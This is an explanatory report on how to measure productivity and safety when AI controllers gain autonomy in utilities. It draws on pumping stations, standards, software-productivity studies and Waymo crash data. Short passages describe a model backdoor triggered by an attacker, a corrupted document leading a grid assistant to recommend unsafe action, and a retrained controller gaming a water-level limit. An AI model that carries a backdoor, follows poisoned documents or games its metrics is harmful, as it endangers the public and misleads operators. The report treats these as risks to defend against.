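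Sheh and Stanley are more encouraging about deployment than the cybersecurity agencies. They want the profile to give operators more confidence to use AI agents and tools. Their examples of suitable systems include agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously within tested guardrails, and plant monitoring that watches for conditions outside the "verified regions of validity", which is close to checking an operating envelope. They promise measurable steps, but the note contains no measurements.

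NIST does not seem to have published a draft of the infrastructure profile by the end of September 2026. Its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the concept note when NIST last updated it on 30 September. NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the underlying framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It has published a preliminary draft of a separate Cyber AI Profile, which is organised around cybersecurity outcomes.

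NIST is also planning guidance on responding to AI incidents, including malfunctions, unintended actions and attacks, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at the workshop behind the plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. This is a reason to have a pumping station return to float switches automatically if its AI system fails during a storm.

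A voluntary NIST document can become binding if a regulator refers to it. Help Net Security reports that in the George Mason study, 87 percent of the obligations to withstand an attack or failure cited outside technical standards, and 61 percent of those citations were to general IT catalogues such as NIST's. So roughly half of these obligations rely on catalogues that omit the hazard analysis physical systems need. A good infrastructure profile would give regulators a better document to cite.

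### Evidence in aviation and banking

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers technical evidence in more detail than any of these general texts. Its 2024 concept paper deals with machine learning that assists a person or works in a team with one. An applicant has to define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. The applicant also has to give a numerical estimate of how well the model's performance will carry over to data it hasn't seen. The concept paper isn't law, but manufacturers have good reason to take it seriously because they can't fit such equipment to an airliner without official approval. The AI Act leaves aircraft almost entirely to aviation law.

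In US banking, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) has given its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Examiners look at whether the bank has defined the system's purpose and permitted uses, how it has classified the risk, and whether people are in or on the loop. The framework also covers testing, auditable records, and independent challenge from inside the bank.

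Much of the bank's evidence concerns how the organisation makes and checks its decisions, while EASA asks whether the model will work in the conditions it will meet. A water company needs both kinds of evidence. A bank examiner's questions would have caught the account at AWS that had broader permissions than anyone had approved, but they might not have revealed that a pump controller's training data contained hardly any storms, which an aviation engineer would check first. If an operator has time for only one kind, the aviation evidence seems more urgent for equipment that can do physical harm within minutes.

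### Qualities without numbers

The four general texts agree on many of the qualities a trustworthy system should have, but almost never on how much of each is enough.

| Text | Status | Qualities it names | Number it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure | Effective oversight, "appropriate" accuracy and robustness, automatic logs | At least six months' storage of logs |
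| OT guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC | Voluntary | Limited active control, thresholds for reverting, traceable decisions | None outside a fictional example |
| Agent guidance, ASD's ACSC | Voluntary | Low-risk tasks, graduated autonomy, reversibility | None |
| Infrastructure profile, Sheh and Stanley | Voluntary, not yet drafted | Deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation, fail-safe operation | None |

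A single legal limit on response time for every pump in Europe would be too strict for some and dangerous for others, because the same well that takes 33 minutes to overflow in dry weather takes less than seven in a storm. Numbers written into law are also slow to change. But a company that sets its own thresholds can choose ones that its controller already meets, and an inspector would have little basis for objecting.

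A regulator could deal with both problems by requiring each operator to record and justify its own numbers before it sees the test results. The AI Act partly does this by requiring providers to declare their systems' accuracy, but the declared accuracy can still be poor.

Whether or not a regulator asks, the water company has to turn the agencies' advice on reverting into a rule that a machine can apply. At the edge of the operating envelope, the well overflows about eight minutes after the pumps wrongly stop. The company might decide that an independent timer returns control to the float switches if the water rises for two minutes while both pumps are idle. The switches would then have about six minutes to start the pumps and bring the level down. Two minutes may be too long, or so short that the timer interrupts sensible pauses. Engineers can check this on a test rig because the rule sets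 a specific limit, which an instruction to degrade gracefully does not.

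## Measuring productivity and what it leaves out

Operators have recorded costs and stoppages for decades, so most productivity measures were in place before the AI systems they are now used to assess. A water company, for example, metered its electricity long before it had an AI controller. The case for an AI system therefore tends to have better data behind it than the case against it. But these data are easy to misread, and some measures can improve while the service gets worse.

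### What operators count

Downtime is the time equipment stands idle when the operator needs it. Maintenance cost covers the parts, labour and contractors that keep it working. Power companies also measure outages from the customer's side, and Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* names the two usual measures, SAIDI for duration and SAIFI for frequency. SAIDI is the total customer-minutes without power divided by the number of customers served. SAIFI is the number of customer interruptions divided by the number of customers served. Dividing SAIDI by SAIFI gives the average time to restore service.

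Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) puts several kinds of loss into one figure. Nakajima introduced it in 1988 as part of a maintenance method for factories, according to Encyclopedia.pub, to compare a machine's real output with its ideal output. The formula is:

OEE = availability × performance × quality

IBM's *What is overall equipment effectiveness?* defines availability as actual production time divided by planned production time, and performance as the machine's output while running divided by the most it could produce in that time. Quality is the share of output that is fit for use. A water treatment plant that runs for 90 percent of its planned hours, at 95 percent of full flow, with 99 percent of its water up to standard, has an overall equipment effectiveness of 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 85 percent.

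Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) multiplies availability, performance and quality, so it treats losses in the three as interchangeable. This suits a factory better than a waterworks. Running at 99 percent of full flow harms nobody, but making 1 percent of the water unfit to drink could make a town ill, and both lower the score by the same 1 percent. Availability also depends on which hours the operator counts as planned. IBM lists scheduled maintenance among the things that affect availability, but an operator who excludes maintenance from those hours will report a higher figure for the same year. *Automation systems and integration* (2014), an ISO standard for such indicators, includes an alternative OEE calculation in an annex, so a buyer should ask which version a vendor used.

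| Measure | Calculation | How it can improve without a better service |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | Hours idle when needed | Staff relabel a breakdown as planned work |
| Maintenance cost | Parts, labour and contractors per year | Staff postpone work that the plant will need later |
| OEE | Availability × performance × quality | A gain in speed offsets a loss in quality |
| Energy per unit | For example, kWh per million litres pumped | A dry year brings fewer storms |
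| Time to restore service | Average minutes without supply per interruption | Extra short interruptions pull down the average |
| Tasks completed without a person | Share of tasks with no human approval or correction | The system stops asking for help |

Average restoration time can also get worse when service improves. Suppose a fault cuts off 1,000 customers, of whom 900 get power back after ten minutes and 100 after five hours. The average is 39 minutes. The utility then installs switches that reconnect the 900 within a minute. Like many utilities, it doesn't count interruptions shorter than five minutes, so the average now covers only the other 100 customers and rises to 300 minutes, although nobody waits longer than before and most customers wait less.

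The share of tasks completed without human intervention is the weakest evidence for granting autonomy, because it rises both when a system works well and when nobody is monitoring it.

### Establishing that a gain is real

The 12 percent energy saving at the pumping station comes from comparing a year under the controller with the previous year under float switches. If the earlier year was wetter, part of the saving is due to weather, because the pumps use more energy per litre during storms. If a contractor cleaned the pumps while installing the controller, part of it is due to cleaning. The company could remove most of this doubt by alternating weekly between the float switches and the controller for a year, then comparing hours with similar inflow. This would also give the float switches the regular use that a fallback needs.

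The controller also has costs. If inflow averages 50 litres a second, the station pumps about 1,580 million litres a year. Saving 11 kWh per million litres would save about 17,000 kWh a year, worth about £3,500 at 20 pence per kWh. An engineer who spends half an hour a day checking the controller, at £40 an hour, costs £7,300 a year. At a single station, the saving doesn't cover the supervision, let alone software licences and testing.

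Across 30 stations the saving rises to about £104,000, but the company could keep the cost of supervision at £7,300 only if the engineer spent one minute a day on each station. If a proposal's safety case relies on close supervision but its budget covers only that one minute, the budget understates the cost of supervision.

The company should also compare the controller with simpler automation, not only with the float switches. A conventional controller with variable-speed pumps can also keep the water higher and run the pumps slowly. If that arrangement uses 83 kWh per million litres, the learned controller accounts for only 2 of the 11 kWh saved, worth about £630 a year at each station, which is a small saving in return for erratic pumping in storms.

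### The generator assessment

In a fictional business case from the joint guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC, an industrial generator keeps failing, which causes high downtime and maintenance costs. The operator wants an AI system that detects potential failures 30 days in advance. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25 percent, maintenance costs fall by 15 percent and overall equipment effectiveness improves by 10 percent. The safety and security requirements are that the data stays protected, that collecting it uses no more than 80 percent of network bandwidth, and that erroneous alarms are "rare" and come with enough context to act on.

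The assessment gives no baseline for any of the three targets, so it is hard to tell whether they are consistent. If downtime starts at 10 percent of planned time and falls by a quarter, availability rises from 90 to 92.5 percent. With performance and quality unchanged, OEE improves by less than 3 percent. Downtime would have to start at about 29 percent for the cut alone to raise OEE by the full 10 percent. Otherwise the generator must also produce more while it runs, which maintenance advice may not achieve.

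More seriously, the assessment omits failures that the system misses. The only risk it includes is that somebody replaces equipment too early. The requirements include reliable failure detection but set no numerical target for it, and a system that never raised an alarm would satisfy the rule about erroneous alarms.

"Rare" is also vaguer than it sounds. Suppose a system assesses each of an operator's 20 generators daily, or 7,300 assessments a year. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent then produces about 73 false alarms. If ten real failures occur and the system catches eight, about nine in ten alarms are false. The agencies address this problem elsewhere in the guidance by telling operators to understand both false positives and false negatives, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives. Staff could raise the alarm threshold to eliminate most of the false alarms,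 but the system might then catch only five of the ten failures.

All three success metrics could improve even if the system misses a serious fault. Catching minor faults prevents many short stoppages, and a rotor with a crack that the system can't detect may not fail during the trial. The cut in maintenance costs is especially ambiguous because both better predictions and skipped inspections would produce it, and skipped inspections might not affect downtime for years.

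The predictive maintenance system in the agencies' example only gives advice. It has read-only access to plant data, and a person still decides whether to shut the generator down. Three business metrics and a limit on false alarms are a reasonable start for choosing such a system, as long as staff keep up their ordinary inspections. They would be a poor basis for letting software cancel an inspection or restart a generator by itself, because none of them limits the damage from a single wrong decision.

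### Activity and results in software

Software development offers unusually detailed evidence on whether more activity means better results, because every change to the code leaves a dated record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The officer chose to measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests, up from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

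But other things at the company had changed too. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, the estimated gain from AI fell to about 1.46 times, just as the pumping station's saving might shrink after a correction for weather. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14 to 18 percent, with wide uncertainty, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

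Human reviewers could not keep up. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review filled much of the gap. Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. The number of merged pull requests, which defined success, did not reflect any of these changes. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not reveal defects that build up slowly.

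Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers to follow work from writing code to releasing it. Adopting every generation of AI tool raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 180 percent. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50 percent and releases by only 30 percent. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, points out that the researchers did not estimate the effect of autonomous agents on releases. It is therefore probably fairer to compare the 30 percent rise in releases with the 140 percent rise in commits from the earlier tools, which is still a large gap. More new apps appeared in the large app stores, but downloads and ratings of new apps did not rise to match.

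The likely bottleneck is people, who still have to review, test and release the code. In Demirer and colleagues' model, each stage's output depends on human effort and on the work arriving from the stage before, and neither can easily replace the other. With the values that best fit the data, even an unlimited supply of incoming work would raise a stage's output by only about 59 percent if human effort stayed the same. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and they can't rule out that users haven't discovered the new apps yet.

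A utility could run into the same bottleneck if a model identifies twice as many worn transformers but the utility has no more crews to replace them. The main result would be a longer backlog. By contrast, a pump controller's savings appear on a meter without a reviewer or customer having to act first. People also use restored power immediately, whereas a new app has to attract users. So the gap between activity and results is probably widest where AI advises people and narrower where it controls equipment directly.

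Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not extrapolate to other fields, and neither study assigned the tools at random. Developers can usually undo a bad change, so a steady rate of reversals is weak evidence about utility equipment, where mistakes have physical consequences. The study by He and colleagues found a clear gain in code repositories created since 2022 but could not confirm one in older repositories. This may be a bad sign for utilities with decades-old control systems, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

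### Quick gains, slow losses and targets

Energy savings accumulate every hour, so a manager can see them within a month. But a rare failure might not appear in one plant's records for decades, even if a new system has made it twice as likely.

A single failure can outweigh many years of routine savings, as happened at the Callide power station in Queensland, Australia. In May 2021, unit C4 lost the power supply to its controls, and its turbine ran out of control and failed catastrophically. The reported causes did not involve AI. The unit was out of service for 1,193 days, according to WattClarity. A generator that is broken down for 5 percent of the year loses about 18 days. Cutting that by a quarter, as in the fictional assessment, would save four and a half days a year, so one generator would need about 260 years to recover the days C4 lost. An operator with 50 generators would need only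 about five. Whether the savings justify the risk therefore depends on how much the AI system changes the chance of such a failure, and a year of good downtime figures is little evidence of that.

CS Energy, the government-owned company that operated Callide, was under pressure from shareholder mandates to save money, according to Create Digital's account of Brady Heywood's inquiry. OHS Career's *Callide report covers issues* quotes the inquiry's finding that the board's metrics "did not include a focus on the management of process safety", which means preventing fires, explosions and other dangerous failures of the plant. Injury figures would not have made up for this omission, because nobody was hurt, according to CS Energy's *Callide Power Station*. It also acknowledges that the company had rated its own safety systems more favourably than the inquiry did.

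Queensland's generating companies now have targets for process safety as well as output, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Energy 2025* (2025). One output target limits forced outages to 5 or 10 percent of the time, and counts only outages that staff could not reasonably have delayed by 48 hours. If a predictive model gives three days' warning of a breakdown, the outage may therefore not count, even if the generator is idle for just as long. The warning is useful because the grid operator can arrange a replacement, but a 25 percent cut in forced outages doesn't mean that generators spend 25 percent fewer hours out of service.

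Targets are supposed to change behaviour, and ISO lists "behaviour management" among the uses of economic indicators. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, because the easiest way to improve the number may not be the improvement managers wanted. For instance, a protective device that shuts down a turbine to save it also adds to downtime, so a downtime target gives staff a reason to make the device less sensitive. Regulation can also distort decisions. Knowledge Problem notes that utilities under traditional US regulation earn profit on capital investment but not on operating expenses such as tree trimming. A utility that can book an AI system as capital may prefer it to more tree trimming, even if the trimming would prevent more outages.

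People don't always game a target. He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had split their work to inflate the count, but the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks could not show what the extra code was worth, but they are a reason to test for gaming before assuming it.

With a learned controller, the distortion can occur without any dishonesty. If the training score rewards only low energy use per million litres, the controller will learn to keep the water level high unless engineers add a penalty for lost storage space.

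### Availability as a safety measure

People who stress the harm caused by delay can answer much of this by pointing out that keeping a service running is itself a matter of public safety. A long power cut can stop home medical equipment, traffic lights and sewage pumps. The main consequence of the Callide failure was an extensive blackout, according to the incident database of the Clean Hydrogen Partnership (2025). An operator who dismisses every productivity figure as a commercial matter will therefore underestimate the harm of waiting.

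How much an availability figure reveals about safety depends on how a lost hour affects customers. A generator that stops on a mild night, with plenty of others in reserve, costs its owner money, but the same stoppage in a heat wave could black out a suburb. Queensland partly allows for this by setting a separate target for availability during the summer peak. At the pumping station, losing one of the two pumps hardly matters in dry weather but could cause a spill in a storm, so the company should also report availability for the hours when the service has no reserve.

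Operators can avoid counting the same benefit twice by treating lost customer-minutes as a safety measure and leaving repair bills and lost sales under productivity. This classification also raises the standard of proof. A vendor that says its system prevents outages is making a safety claim, and should have to show that conventional switching equipment would not have prevented the same outages.

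## Measuring safety

As a safety measure, lost customer-minutes count only harm that has already happened. Before granting autonomy, a company also has to estimate harm that may be years away, such as a spill that its new pump controller would cause once in twenty years. Engineers trace how a wrong action could lead to harm and estimate how often each step would occur.

### From a wrong action to harm

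The tracing is called hazard analysis. Its usual vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, applies that vocabulary to AI. Harm is injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. At the pumping station, the hazard is the sewage, the hazardous event is an overflow of the wet well, and the harm is the damage done when sewage enters someone's home.

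Engineers work backwards from the overflow to its possible causes. The controller could cause one by stopping both pumps (an error of commission) or by not starting the second pump when the inflow rises (an error of omission). Sharma and Pursiainen note that such errors can begin in the inputs, the algorithm's processing or the execution of its output. The second pump might stay off because a sensor reads low, the controller misjudges a correct reading, or its command never reaches the motor. An extra sensor helps only with the low reading.

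The engineers then list the protection layers between each error and the harm. This station has three: the two-minute timer that returns control to the float switches, a high-water alarm that calls an operator, and the float mechanism on the bypass valve. The timer acts only when both pumps are idle, so it protects against a controller that stops both pumps but not one that fails to start the second when it is needed. The company could fix this by making the timer depend only on the water level. The bypass protects the street only by polluting the river.

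IEC 61508 ranks inherently safe design first among the ways to reduce risk, followed by guards and protective devices, then information for users. A bigger well would be inherently safe design, the timer is a protective device, and a warning in the operators' manual is information for users. The controller keeps the water higher, which makes the system less inherently safe and more dependent on the timer.

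### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Each system carries out one or more safety functions, such as starting pumps before a well overflows. IEC 61508 grades these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how rarely they fail dangerously. It uses one scale for functions needed no more than once a year and another for those needed more often or all the time.

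| Level | Low demand: chance of failure each time the plant needs it | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A timer that activates once a decade belongs on the low-demand scale, while a controller that sets pump speeds all day would belong on the hourly scale if no other safeguard prevented its mistakes from harming the public.

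To qualify for a SIL, a system must have a low enough failure rate, and engineers must also design, test and document it as the standard prescribes. The standard sets both requirements because it covers two kinds of failure. Hardware fails at random as parts wear out, and engineers can estimate how often. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design error, and recurs under the same conditions until somebody changes the design or the procedure. A learned controller's mistakes are mostly systematic, so if one copy responds wrongly to an unusual storm, every other copy probably will too.

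### AI inside and outside the safety function

According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI, and some forbid it. Its technical report offers guidance instead of requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of that report, includes an example classification based on two questions.

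One way to classify AI technology is by whether engineers can show that it is safe. They can do so for Class I with existing standards, and for Class II with additional methods. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report describing these classes came out. Deep-learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries that run them can be Class I.

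The other criterion is the usage level, which describes how closely the AI is involved in a safety function. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system and either makes decisions (A1) or only supports them, for example with diagnostics (A2). At level B, engineers use it only to develop the system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, it is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function.

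The example for level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The pump controller fits this description well. It doesn't operate the timer, but each of its mistakes may require the timer to act. Running the controller and the timer on separate hardware does not stop the controller from making more mistakes, so it would not support a vendor's claim to level D.

Level D accepts any class of AI, while level C has no known route for Class III. A small controller with a few inputs could plausibly be Class II, whereas a language-model agent in the same job looks more like Class III. Levels A to C also assume that the model stops learning before it goes into service, because further learning would gradually change the behaviour that engineers tested.

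A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. Part 1 will set requirements, including some for non-AI safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry at the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. None of the three appears to have been published by early October 2026. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April, the latest stage recorded in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Even when finished, Part 1 will supplement existing safety standards rather than replace them, so a utility that buys a controller this year still has to make its own case that the controller is safe.

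### The rule of three

Part of that case is statistical. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to about 5 percent when λn equals 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a record without failures would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

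A controller must run for about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show a rate below one in a million per hour, the upper limit of SIL 2. This would take a single unit running continuously some 342 years. SIL 1 would take 34 years and SIL 3 more than 3,400. If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of operating hours, and the time required for SIL 2 increases from 342 years to 541.

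Under the same rule, one year without a spill at the pumping station gives an upper bound of three spills a year, which is too many to call safe. If the station spilled once every two years under the old float switches, the company would need six years without a spill to show with the same confidence that the controller is no worse.

All of this assumes that future hours will resemble past ones. Only about 350 hours of the station's year were stormy, and if spills happen only in storms, the other 8,400 hours add almost no evidence of safety. How well a controller copes with changed conditions is measured separately. The assumption also fails if somebody has tampered with the model. Sharma and Pursiainen describe backdoors that leave a model working normally until a trigger activates them. No number of hours without a failure bounds that risk, because the failure occurs when an attacker triggers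 it rather than at random.

### Pooled records, simulation and prior evidence

A company can shorten the wait by pooling the records of many units. In principle, 342 controllers running for a year provide the same evidence as one running for 342 years, so a company with 30 stations would need about eleven and a half years. This only works if the units run the same software in similar wells and fail independently. If one storm hits all 30 stations on the same night, that night provides evidence about only one storm. Strictly speaking, an updated controller is also a new controller, so someone has to justify counting the hours from before the update. A good average can also hide one station with an odd-shaped well that floods every other winter.

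Simulation accumulates test miles much faster than road testing. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that its developers used to test the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. They ran about 6,000 episodes over 936 hours and measured a crash roughly every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The planner had perfect information about its surroundings, so this rate excludes crashes that perception errors would cause.

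A result that bad is useful even if the simulator is crude, because engineers can study the crashes and decide whether they could happen on a road. A good result requires much more trust in the simulator, which has to reproduce the rare events that cause harm, and do so about as often as they really occur. The water company already knows that its simulator failed to predict how the pumps behave in storms, and a million simulated storms without a spill would not fix that.

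Prior evidence is a record from somewhere else, such as a vendor's earlier customers, and it is hard to decide how much of it to count. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies an insurance method that gives past experience partial weight when driverless cars move into new conditions. Suppose a vendor reports 40 station-years without a spill in another region, and the water company then has one year of its own without a spill. If the vendor's record gets full weight, the upper bound is 3/41, or 0.07 spills a year. At a quarter weight it is 3/11, or 0.27, and at zero weight it is 3. Because the bound depends so heavily on the weight, the company should choose the weight before hearing the vendor's opinion, and should ask whether the wells and storms in the vendor's record resembled its own.

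### What Waymo's miles can establish

Driverless cars are the best public example of measuring safety with large exposure. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operates cars with nobody behind the wheel in several US cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the latest peer-reviewed crash comparison from Waymo's own research. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles.

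Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the areas where it operates. According to its safety data page, the benchmarks come from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. The company weights the benchmarks towards the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human injury figures because about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported.

Kusano and colleagues split the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and that single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly. An earlier paper from the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes.

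Waymo has since published larger figures, without peer review. Through December 2025, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles and been in 10 intersection crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 262. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes with injuries, with 57 for Waymo and 102 for human drivers, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. By June 2026, the total was 271.3 million miles, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

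The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside group funded by US car insurers, also studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers and an injury-crash rate 81 percent lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Because two groups of researchers found such a wide gap, it is reasonable to believe that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

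The size of the benefit is less certain. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 percent fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Both figures can be right, because IIHS counted every crash that a person would normally report to the police, not just those with injuries, and the figures cover different periods. But the choice of what to count has changed the result more than another hundred million miles of driving would. The IIHS researchers also had to judge which of 736 crashes across all companies a reasonable person would have reported, and they chose 22 percent.

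A large dataset can also make results for its subsets seem more reliable than they are. Waymo's data page gives a 100 percent reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Austin, because its cars had none in 10.7 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9. A system as dangerous as those drivers would have a 15 percent chance of having no such crashes over that distance. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on Waymo's rate is 0.28 such crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.18. The same 100 percent is much better evidence in Los Angeles, where Waymo's cars also had none but human drivers would have had almost six.

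It is even harder to show that self-driving cars have fewer fatal crashes. US drivers have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show a lower rate, a self-driving fleet would have to drive between 214 and 273 million miles without one. Clubic reports that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

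Critics reasonably object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles partly answers this objection. It found that injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all drivers and 90 percent lower than for drivers of the newest cars. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University also argues that aggregate safety dashboards can understate edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). For example, a robotaxi that stops in a junction may block an ambulance without crashing.

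A utility can use some of Waymo's methods even though it can't match Waymo's mileage. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their driverless miles. Similarly, a count of spills means little unless the utility also records how many hours the AI system was in control and how many of those hours were stormy.

### What an independent layer changes

Few utilities will ever have millions of comparable hours, but an independent protection layer, such as an interlock, reduces how much they need to prove about the AI. An interlock is a device that automatically blocks an unsafe action or forces a safe one, as the station's timer does when it returns control of the pumps to the float switches. A dangerous demand is a mistake by the controller that would cause harm if the interlock failed.

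Suppose the controller creates 0.1 dangerous demands a year, or one a decade, and the interlock fails once in 100 demands. Harmful events then occur 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years.

Without the interlock, the company would have to show that the controller itself causes harm no more than 0.001 times a year, which by the rule of three takes 3,000 station-years without harm. The interlock reduces this to 30 station-years without a dangerous demand, because the company then has to show only that such demands stay below 0.1 a year. A company with 30 stations could have that evidence after one year, if the stations' failures are independent. Evidence about the interlock is also easier to collect, because staff can test it at any time. Ten tests at each station would make 300, and if the interlock passed them all, the upper bound on its probability of failure would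 be one in 100.

The assumed 0.1 a year is already ambitious. For a control system not built as a safety system, IEC 61508 does not allow a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year.

The "once in 100 demands" figure also depends on maintenance. If an interlock develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average, and staff test it every year, each fault goes unnoticed for about six months. The interlock is out of action about 1 percent of the time (0.02 faults per year × 0.5 years per fault). If the company stops testing for ten years, a fault lasts five years on average, and the interlock is out of action about 10 percent of the time.

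Suppose a software update makes the controller worse, and dangerous demands rise tenfold to one a year. Harmful events rise to 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one in a century, although the interlock works as well as before. The company is unlikely to notice the change from its spill record, because a station still has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a spill. To return to the old level of risk, the company could undo the update or install an interlock that fails only once in 1,000 demands. Whoever makes the final decision should deliberately judge whether one harmful event a century is tolerable.

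### When layers fail together

The multiplication works only if the controller's mistakes and the interlock's failures are independent. Suppose both rely on the same level sensor, and grease makes it read low. The controller then fails to start the pump, and the interlock fails to step in. If one dangerous demand in ten has a cause that also disables the interlock, the rate of harmful events is 0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.011 a year, eleven times the original estimate. Even if only one demand in 100 has a shared cause, the rate nearly doubles.

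An engineer who wants to reduce the risk further should therefore look for shared causes of failure, usually sensors, power supplies, networks, maintenance crews and software, before buying a better interlock. Two float switches from the same faulty batch are poor backups for each other, as are two copies of the same model. A simple non-AI layer helps because it fails for different reasons than the model does. For example, a float switch responds directly to the water level and doesn't depend on training data.

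An AI system can also weaken a layer of protection that is physically separate from it. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) imagine a language-model assistant that helps a grid operator diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts a document that the assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible action, and the operator, in a hurry, accepts it. The action may alter the settings of protection equipment that the assistant itself cannot access. A company that relies on an interlock should require someone to approve changes to the interlock's settings without using the AI system's advice.

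Thapa and colleagues also warn that a compromised AI supply chain can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. Even a perfect interlock at each station is then under more strain than the arithmetic suggests, because the demands reach every station on the same night and crews can't be at all 30 at once to deal with any that get through.

### Signals that arrive before harm

Harm is too rare to be a useful measure of safety, so the company should count events that can lead to harm. Four types of event are particularly useful, provided a machine can detect them.

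| Signal | Definition | Rule at the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock activation | An independent protection layer acts | The timer hands the pumps to the float switches |
| Limit violation | A command or a plant reading goes outside its stated limit | Total change in pump speed exceeds the hourly limit |
| Near miss | An event stops just short of harm | Water peaks within ten centimetres of overflowing |
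| Unsafe omission | The system fails to take a necessary action in time | The second pump is still off a minute after the water passes its starting level |

These signals would have revealed the bad update. At 0.1 dangerous demands per station per year, 30 stations should produce about three genuine interlock activations a year. After the update, they would produce about 30. If nothing had changed, the chance of eight or more in a year would be only about 1 percent, so the company would have good grounds for concern within months. It would still have a 74 percent chance of seeing no spills in the year after the update.

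A low count of interlock activations is reassuring only if the interlock works, because a broken timer never activates. A high count can be a false alarm because some activations interrupt sensible pauses, so an engineer has to separate these from the activations that were needed. The company should report each signal per thousand hours of AI control, with storms reported separately, or a dry year will look like an improvement. If engineers retrain the controller with a penalty for crossing a water limit, it may learn to hold the water a centimetre below that limit, so it helps to record how close the water came to the limit as well as whether it crossed.

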